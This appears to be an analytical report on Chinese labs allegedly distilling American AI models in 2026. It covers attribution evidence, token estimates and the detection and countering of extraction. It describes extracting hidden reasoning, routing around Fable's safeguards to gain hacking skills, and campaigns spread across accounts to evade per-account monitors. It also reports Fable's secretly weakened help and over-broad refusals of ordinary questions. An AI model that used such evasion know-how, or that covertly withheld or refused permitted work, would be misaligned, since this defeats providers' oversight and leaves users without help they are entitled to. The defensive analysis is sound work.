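Outsiders cannot run the obvious test of how much distillation helped a leading Chinese model, which is to train it twice, with and without a competitor's answers, and compare the results. According to CNAS, they lack the original model, the developer's own training data, and the answers the developer collected from American models. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

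Smaller experiments are affordable, but they usually stop after the student has trained on the teacher's examples. A leading developer goes on to filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Experiments that stop earlier can't show whether this later training builds on what the student learned from the teacher or would have produced the same skills anyway. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, whereas CNAS expects the gains from each stage to build on one another.

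Benchmark scores also cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains through distillation. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, charts American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that these scores do not show how much of the change came from distillation.

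CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This pattern doesn't show whether distillation is responsible either. Distillation could explain it, since answers about programming are easy to collect and check, but a developer with limited computing power would also have good reason to concentrate on programming, because customers pay for it.

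CNAS recommends more controlled experiments with different distillation methods and model sizes. These would help clarify how the gains change with scale, but the results could quickly become outdated, because using a teacher model to grade a problem that takes 10 million tokens to solve may have a very different effect from using it to grade one that takes 10,000.

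## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Outsiders can't measure how much distillation improved a leading Chinese model, so the public argument relies on reports of how much data Chinese developers collected. Nearly all the numbers come from Anthropic, which published some in February and September 2026 and sent others to two senators in June. OpenAI, Google and the US government have made similar accusations with fewer figures.

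### The accusations

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek since early 2025. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, says that OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating after DeepSeek released R1. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate leading American models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). DEV Community reports that OpenAI sent the memo to the House Select Committee on China and alleged in it that DeepSeek hid its traffic behind other companies' routing services.

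Uren (2026) writes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that Google also reported a campaign of about 100,000 queries to its Gemini models that month. CNAS puts the number at over 100,000 and says the aim was to extract reasoning traces. Google did not name anyone, so its report supports the general claim that people distil American models on a large scale, but not the accusation against any particular company.

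On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) repeated the accusation against all four companies and extended it to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

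The table gives Anthropic's counts. "Agentic" work means tasks that a model carries out over many steps, often using other software.

| Company | Reported | Period | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to censors |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision |
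| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Not stated | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day case | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
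| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Not stated | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day case | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter came after 1 May, the September count includes at least 122 million more. Either Alibaba's traffic grew sharply after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Growth is plausible, since 122 million exchanges over the remaining eight weeks would average a little over 2 million a day, and Anthropic reports a daily peak of nearly 3 million.

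### What the developers did with the exchanges

Much of the traffic was probably not simply training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi models to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had asked Kimi to analyse CCTV footage of a person being followed around Chengdu. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from some customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

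These customers got a stronger model than they had ordered, unlike people who get a cheap substitute from a transfer station. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. Real customers' requests are valuable for training because good prompts are scarce. But Anthropic's count would also include any exchanges that Moonshot forwarded and never saved.

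Xiaomi reportedly worked the other way round, answering its customers with its own MiMo models and then replaying the conversations through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model to collect those conversations. Its main evidence is that most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. But Xiaomi could also have had the idea of replaying the conversations only after the trial had produced them.

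Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already taken from Claude. It also wanted hacking skills for its GLM-5.3 model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried Fable, Anthropic's top public model, but gave up because of the safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which Zhipu's employees thought were less well protected.

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Chinese programmers have long suspected that logs from intermediaries reach AI developers, and this is the most specific public claim that they do. Anthropic did not name the vendors or say how many transcripts they sold, and the intermediaries it mentions include apps and routing services, so the claim doesn't establish that transfer stations make their profits by selling logs.

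MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic and OpenAI models but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service exists to harvest customers' exchanges with the models. The choice of models is weak evidence for this, because customers in China don't need a proxy to reach Chinese models. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, though it would also suit a company that wanted to profit from resale without attracting attention.

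### How Anthropic identified the companies

A proxy hides the customer's name and network address, so Anthropic could not identify customers from those alone. In February it said it had combined network addresses with metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) and signs of shared infrastructure. For some campaigns, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

The accounts attributed to DeepSeek sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. This indicates that a single operation ran many accounts, but that operation could just as easily be a reseller as a laboratory. Anthropic also says it traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is stronger because, if Anthropic described the matches accurately, they are unlikely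 to be coincidental.

Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. It detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also want the newest model, so the switch is weak evidence of who was sending the requests, but it does suggest that somebody was managing the accounts centrally.

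Shared account pools make attribution harder. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to attribute individual requests, not just accounts. Alibaba added the same fixed instruction to every request in its main pipeline, which may have made that traffic easy to identify. Anthropic has not explained how it sorted the rest. A mistake could move millions of exchanges from one company's total to another's, but it would not change the finding that several Chinese developers were distilling Claude.

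### What outsiders can check, and the replies

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic has not published the requests, the account records or the metadata. Its September report lists web domains and a network address used in a dating-app fraud, but nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reasons for that, including customers' privacy and the risk of showing distillers how it caught them. Still, SCSP is right to label the counts "provider-reported allegations".

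No court has examined the evidence either. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the companies when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the February accusations. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the matter. In its February announcement, it argued that distillation strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported, and the June letter went to senators shortly before a hearing on AI.

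One publicly visible clue is that Chinese models sometimes say they are Claude. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert explains that a model trained to predict text picks up phrases that recur in it, and he takes these statements as a sign of training on Claude's reasoning. But they don't show how much of that reasoning a developer used, or whether it came from fraudulent accounts. Datasets of Claude's reasoning are also available on Hugging Face.

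The accused companies have said little, and their lack of an immediate response to reporters is neither an admission nor a denial. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February, according to Newswav's *Chinese AI firms accused of illicitly copying Claude model*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander". In July the Ministry of Commerce gave the government's first direct answer to the charges against Moonshot, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and any legal basis, and that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. It also said that many American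 companies had distilled Chinese models.

The timing argument is somewhat persuasive when the alleged teacher model is only a few weeks old, but it is weak against campaigns that, according to the American account, have been running since 2024 or 2025 and switch to each new model as it appears.

### How many tokens 16 million exchanges might contain

Anthropic reports exchanges, but what matters for training is the amount and quality of text. Nathan Lambert made the most widely used conversion in Interconnects, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

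$$16\text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 160\text{ billion tokens}$$

$$16\text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 400\text{ billion tokens}$$

Lambert rounded the range to 150 to 400 billion tokens and thought that so much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. CNAS wrote that, even divided among the three companies, the data would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data. But an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, or roughly one order of magnitude.

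The companies' shares were also very unequal. At Lambert's rates, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to between 130 and 325 billion tokens, and Moonshot's to between 34 and 85 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion. That is less than DeepSeek's own R1 dataset, which CNAS used as its yardstick, so the comparison is reversed for DeepSeek. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model.

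The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models lists two open collections of about a million prompts each. Tülu 3, from 2024, averages around 500 tokens per prompt, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning collection from 2025, averages more than 8,000. At 500 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain only 8 billion tokens. Coding agents use much more text than that, so Lambert's range is reasonable for MiniMax, but a good part of the text may be repetition. An agent typically resends the earlier conversation with each request, and the student model learns nothing from repeated copies of the same file.

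A second difficulty is that the R1 figure describes a finished dataset, whereas the exchanges include wrong and duplicate answers that developers throw away. When developers use Claude to grade an attempt, it may read thousands of tokens and return a single mark. R1's dataset is also small by 2026 standards. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable.

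Anthropic's September counts fit the method even less well. They add up to about 190 million exchanges, or between 1.9 and 4.75 trillion tokens at the same rates, which is roughly 95 to 240 times the size of the Olmo 3 dataset. The average exchange was probably much shorter than Lambert assumed, and the developers were probably also using Claude for a great deal besides collecting examples.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

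The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) called the advisory's detail about individual companies unusually specific.

Some of this detail goes beyond what Anthropic had published. The agencies list OpenAI, Google and xAI models among the teacher models, and say that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding skills of its Step 4 model in late 2025 and early 2026. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. By the middle of 2026, according to CyberInsider's account of the advisory, Z.AI's haul from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had reached billions of tokens. Five of the six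 companies also appear in Anthropic's reports, which is some corroboration, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic.

The section on DeepSeek wrongly says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model listed, came out in February 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so neither could have helped train the original R1 or V3.

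The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 and V3.2 later in the year. Most of the list would then be possible, but the dates would be wrong, because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled all twelve models at some point, but the list can't establish which of them contributed to R1, the model that made the company's reputation.

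Moonshot's list also has odd entries, including the open-weight GPT-oss-20b, which can be used without an account, and GPT-3, which was five years old when the alleged campaign began.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The distilled data also need not have cost much. Fortune (2026) gives the price of Fable's output as $50 per million tokens. At that price, a dataset the size of R1's would cost $320,000. A distiller mainly saves the cost of developing the teacher, which would not appear among its own expenses.

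The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They do not compare distillation with the companies' spending on chips, staff and their own data. A company can run a large, sophisticated campaign to get something useful but not essential, especially when resellers offer it at a tenth of the normal price. The advisory is reasonable evidence that six companies distilled American models, but it doesn't establish that they could not have managed without distillation.

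### Moonshot, Fable and Kimi K3

The most prominent accusation about a single model concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Six days later, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable to build the model, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials made similar claims. The September advisory repeated the accusation and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data.

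There was little time to distill Fable 5 into K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted the model, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide for a time. A developer could add some new examples in the last few weeks of training, but could hardly build a model around them. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher.

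Anthropic's September report doesn't support the accusation either. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it describes attempts on Fable only in Zhipu's case. Most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The White House may have information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, but on the public evidence, K3 is much more likely to have benefited from Opus than from Fable.

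### How much Chinese developers depend on distillation

The White House's position has been inconsistent. In the memo of 23 April, Kratsios described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but played down the results. He said that distilled models fall short of the originals and only appear to match American ones, and that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in them, Axios reported. By July the administration was treating K3 as a serious threat. SCSP cites a comparison on Epoch AI's combined index of model capabilities that puts K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163, a gap that does not suggest K3 is fragile.

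CNAS makes the best case that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Its main argument is that these are capable companies in a fierce market, for whom spending so much effort on something that didn't work would be "a remarkable strategic error". This shows that the companies expect distillation to help, but not how much, because they would behave the same way whether it saved them three months or two years.

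CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must break free from "their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has few equivalents of the American companies that sell expert-written training data, so developers may be getting such data from American models instead. Interconnected, a newsletter not related to Lambert's Interconnects, replies that a business selling data is easy to start and that Chinese suppliers will appear if there is demand. It expects that losing access would temporarily set some laboratories back, and that independent ones would suffer more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data. But the largest campaign Anthropic has reported was by Alibaba, which is itself a big technology company and may use distillation because it is convenient.

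Several sceptics accept that distillation happens but dispute its importance. The AI researcher Beren (2026) calls data from the best models a very efficient way to get a student model started on reasoning, but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because the student has to produce its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Those attempts use most of the computing power at that stage, and text from Claude cannot replace them.

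Anthropic's September report weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Zhipu had Claude judge other models' outputs, write practice tasks and build the tests for them. Alibaba used Claude to help create training environments for its models. An American model can therefore contribute to reinforcement learning even though the student model makes the attempts. Lambert thought Fable was too expensive to use as a grader, but Zhipu used the older Opus 4.6. His judgment that DeepSeek's use was negligible is also out of date. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times the February total. But some of those exchanges were forwarded customer requests, so the training data did not necessarily grow as much.

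Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to build internal software, which is ordinary programming rather than distillation, and the agencies say MiniMax did the same with Claude Code. A Chinese developer that lost access to Claude would therefore lose a good coding tool as well as a source of training data. Losing the tool might slow its progress, making it even harder to tell how much it had gained from distillation.

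Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it did not publish the results in the report. Those results would be more useful than another count of exchanges, because nobody outside the companies can say how much another million exchanges would improve a student model already trained on ten million.

### The charge that American companies do the same

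Many critics mocked Anthropic's February announcement, pointing out that the company had itself trained on other people's work. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. It faced a separate case over collecting Reddit posts.

The comparison embarrasses Anthropic more than it helps the Chinese companies. Even if Anthropic took books without permission, that did not give DeepSeek a right to open accounts under false names. But the comparison makes it harder to argue that training on someone else's output is theft in itself, because American developers defend much of their own data collection as fair use.

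The Ministry of Commerce's claim that American companies distil Chinese models is at least partly true. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Moonshot publishes Kimi's parameters for download, so neither company needed a false account to use it.

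Kratsios made a similar distinction in July. He praised "legitimate AI distillation" for making smaller and more efficient models, and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On that view, legitimacy depends on how a developer got access to the teacher model. The distinction is clear enough between two companies, but it is harder to apply once a third is involved. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, as the American accusations suggest, then Thinking Machines may have openly acquired some of the capabilities that Moonshot took in secret.

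## How AI providers detect and counter diversion

To catch distillation, a provider usually has to recognise a pattern across many requests, because a single request can look ordinary. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement included a request, similar to ones distillers had sent, that told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Proxies make the pattern harder to recognise by scattering the requests among accounts.

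### What each company can see

CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds: what the customer asks for, who the customer is, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. The company that runs the model sees nearly all of this for its direct customers. Amazon, not Anthropic, runs the model for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

A routing service such as OpenRouter can forward its customers' requests under its own account. It also divides the requests among several model hosts, so no host sees the full volume. It has the records that would connect a request to a customer, but CNAS notes that it has no obligation to share them. Some companies instead run routing software on their own servers, so no third party has those records.

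| Signal | Direct customer | Through a routing service | Through a transfer station |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer asks | The host sees every prompt and answer | The host sees only the prompts sent to it | The host sees the prompts, mixed with other people's |
| Who the customer is | Account, email and payment details | The routing service's account | An account in someone else's name |
| Where requests come from | The customer's network address | The routing service's servers | The station's servers or a rented household connection |
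| Behaviour over time | Volume, timing and choice of models | A fragment of the customer's activity | Activity spread over many accounts |

A transfer station can disguise its customers' identity, location and habits, but not their prompts.

### Prompts

Anthropic checks prompts with classifiers, which are separate AI systems trained to recognise particular kinds of request. Some are designed to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write down the steps that led to it.

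In its issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that every extraction method it describes also has harmless uses, including asking a model to grade answers or criticise someone's reasoning. A maths teacher preparing worked solutions might send the same prompt as someone distilling the model. A classifier that judges one prompt at a time will therefore miss some distillation or flag some honest customers, and probably both.

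Researchers have tried comparing whole batches of prompts instead. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, arranged so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares a new batch with a sample of past traffic from ordinary customers. A very simple comparison of this kind would measure the distance between the two averages:

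$$D=\left\lVert \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\phi(q_i^{t})-\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}\phi(q_i^{b})\right\rVert$$

Here $\phi$ converts a prompt into numbers, $q_i^t$ is one of the $N_t$ prompts in the new batch, and $q_i^b$ is one of the $N_b$ ordinary prompts. If the new batch is almost all hard programming problems, $D$ is large. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or everyone who used the API in the past few minutes.

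A provider can use a detector that measures how unusual a batch of traffic is without knowing a distiller's methods. The provider only needs to know what its normal traffic looks like. But the detector can also flag honest customers who do something unusual, such as starting a large new project.

### Identity

Anthropic introduced a photo-ID check in April 2026. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users for ID when they use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. They must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic rejects scans, photocopies and digital IDs, which rules out the easiest forgeries.

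Anthropic's revised privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July, covers ID checks for free, Pro and Max accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face a check. Anthropic also hasn't published how many users fail. In 2025, OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations seeking API access to some of its most advanced models.

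An ID check is fairly good at stopping one person from opening hundreds of accounts, but much weaker against merchants who recruit real people to verify accounts for them, because each person's face matches their passport. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, but the instructions don't require them to disclose their owners. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could supply all the required details truthfully.

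The checks also burden honest users, who must hand over sensitive documents. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic says it can view them but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic also promises to share them only with its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires otherwise. This protects privacy, but it means Anthropic can't simply send a suspicious selfie to Google and ask whether the same face has appeared there.

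Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Network addresses

A network address gives a rough location and often shows whether a request came from a home, an office or a data centre. Providers can block addresses in China and look for accounts whose traffic comes from the same server. Anthropic used matching addresses as part of its case against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

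Blocking known relays works only for a while. CNAS points out that transfer stations use the same cloud companies as legitimate businesses, so blocking a whole cloud company would also cut off those businesses. It adds that operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update the blocklists. Bans do make the stations more expensive to run, but one large station, CloseAI, has evidently planned for them, since it includes a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses.

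### Behaviour

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing an account's usage with what its plan is meant for, and watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed. A premium subscription meant for one person but shared among a team of developers would show both signs.

These signs show that an account is busy, but not why. A transfer station that divides a plan among 12 hobbyists can look much like a laboratory collecting training data, and so can a programmer who leaves several AI agents working overnight. The content of the prompts helps to tell these users apart. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that U.S. agencies described thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, which neither hobbyists nor most programmers would send.

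Anthropic says it has also built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts, such as the synchronised traffic it attributed to DeepSeek. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) similarly tries to identify the software that distributes the requests. An operator can replace an account in minutes but may keep using the same software.

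### Why a good test can flag mostly honest customers

Providers almost never publish how often their detectors are wrong. Anthropic's February announcement gives no error rates for any of its tools. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said the model's safeguards against hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry, and distillation together triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions. It acknowledged that some harmless requests triggered them but did not say how many, and it gave no separate figure for distillation.

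Error rates matter a great deal here because so few customers are distillers or resellers. Consider an invented example in which a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. Its test catches 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It therefore flags 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, or 123,500 in total. The share of flagged accounts that are really fraudulent is

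$$\frac{0.95\times 25{,}000}{0.95\times 25{,}000+0.01\times 9{,}975{,}000}=\frac{23{,}750}{123{,}500}\approx 19\%$$

If the provider banned every flagged account, about four in five of those accounts would be honest. Even if the test caught all 25,000 fraudulent accounts, only about 20 percent of flagged accounts would be fraudulent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the test wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest accounts instead of 1 percent, about 70 percent of flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

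Linking accounts is another way to reduce false alarms. In the invented example, suppose shared payment details let the provider sort all its accounts into pairs, each either entirely honest or entirely fraudulent. The provider acts only when the test flags both accounts in a pair. If the two results are independent, this happens to 90.25 percent of fraudulent pairs ($0.95^2$) but only 0.01 percent of honest pairs ($0.01^2$). The provider would flag about 11,281 fraudulent pairs and 499 honest ones, so about 96 percent of flagged pairs would be fraudulent. The share of fraud caught would fall only slightly, from 95 percent to 90.25 percent.

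Grouping would work less well in practice, because two honest people who share a payment card are often colleagues doing the same unusual work. Suppose that when the test wrongly flags one honest account, it has a 10 percent chance of also flagging the other account in the pair. The number of honest pairs flagged then rises to about 4,988, and the provider is right about only 69 percent of the pairs it flags. That is still far better than 19 percent, but the benefit of grouping depends heavily on how similar the honest customers in a pair are.

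*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested query monitoring on logged traffic. The extraction campaigns sent questions resembling a training dataset and spread them over many accounts, each no busier than an ordinary user's. Monitors that checked accounts individually caught essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that checked groups of accounts caught them in 86 to 100 percent of weeks on previously unseen data, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent.

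These are some of the only published numbers on detecting distributed distillation, but they come from researchers rather than a provider's own system, and they apply to fairly naive campaigns. The monitor detects groups of accounts that shift to the same topics, so a customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller. Ordinary users also sometimes shift to the same topics at the same time, for example when a class gets an assignment. In the study, this harmless coordination doubled between two periods of the same log, so a false-alarm rate that a provider set in one period could be badly wrong months later.

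A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it. Anthropic's case against the Chinese companies relied on further evidence, such as metadata that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Providers can check a few thousand accounts this way, but 123,500 would probably be too many.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider that can't identify every distiller can try to make its models' answers less useful for training. The most common method is to hide the model's reasoning trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

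In the *DistillGuard* experiment, training on answers without the reasoning more than halved the student model's maths score, which gives some idea of how much withholding the reasoning can hinder distillation. However, a summary of the reasoning reveals more than a bare answer, and a distiller can notice that the training has gone badly and discard the result.

Providers that hide a model's reasoning also have to prevent people from extracting it. According to CNAS, people can still trick American models into revealing their reasoning, and most of the campaigns that Anthropic described in September sought reasoning traces. Hiding the reasoning also keeps honest users from checking it to find where the model went wrong.

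### Giving suspects a different answer

When a request to Fable 5 is flagged as suspected distillation, Anthropic's apps send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API instead blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal, although developers can choose to have an older model answer.

An honest customer who triggers this safeguard by mistake knows what happened, but so does a distiller. Although the safeguard protects Fable's new capabilities, the distiller can still collect answers from Opus 4.8, and Opus models were already the main source for Moonshot's campaign.

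Anthropic briefly tried a hidden safeguard for a different purpose. At launch, Fable secretly gave weaker help to people building frontier language models, for example when they were designing AI chips or systems for training on many computers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* quotes the original text, which shows that the response to suspected distillation was always visible.

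Nathan Lambert called the hidden safeguard "appalling", and other critics worried that researchers would no longer be able to test the model properly. Anthropic gave in the next evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic now visibly sends these requests to an Opus model too.

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers without telling the account holder. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes are less thorough reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The agencies argue that a distiller who knows about the change will switch to another route. They say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a company can do this only if it knows who they are.

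In the invented example, a provider that secretly altered the answers of every flagged account would give 99,750 honest customers worse or at least different answers. Wrongly banned customers can appeal, but these customers wouldn't know that anything had changed. The changes also may not stay secret for long, since the agencies say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Hidden changes make more sense for an account that a provider has investigated thoroughly than for one that a classifier has merely flagged.

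Even visible safeguards can hinder honest users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in an independent test. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. One journalist triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?" These mistakes came from filters for biology and similar subjects, not from filters for distillation, but they show how often a cautious filter can interrupt ordinary work. Anthropic had made its filters broad so that it could release Fable sooner, and it narrowed them later.

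### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed altering the text so that it stays useful to a reader but teaches a student model badly. The method changes the teacher's probabilities for the next token before the teacher picks one:

$$\tilde q(v)=\frac{q(v)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}}{\sum_{u\in V}q(u)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(u)}}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the teacher's original probability for token $v$, $\tilde q(v)$ is the new probability, and $V$ is the vocabulary. $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much training on $v$ would reduce a student's performance. $\lambda$ sets how strongly that estimate affects the choice of token, and when $\lambda$ is zero the probabilities stay the same.

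Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 60 percent to "loop", 30 percent to "index" and 10 percent to all other tokens combined. "Index" would be worse for a student to learn from, so the method doubles its weight. The weights are then 60, 60 and 10, which give new probabilities of about 46, 46 and 8 percent. The teacher now writes "index" more often, so a student that copies it becomes slightly worse, and these effects add up over a long reasoning trace.

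The provider doesn't know which student model the distiller will train, so it estimates the damage to that model using a small model of its own. In the researchers' tests on maths problems, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. The effect also held for a student from a different model family.

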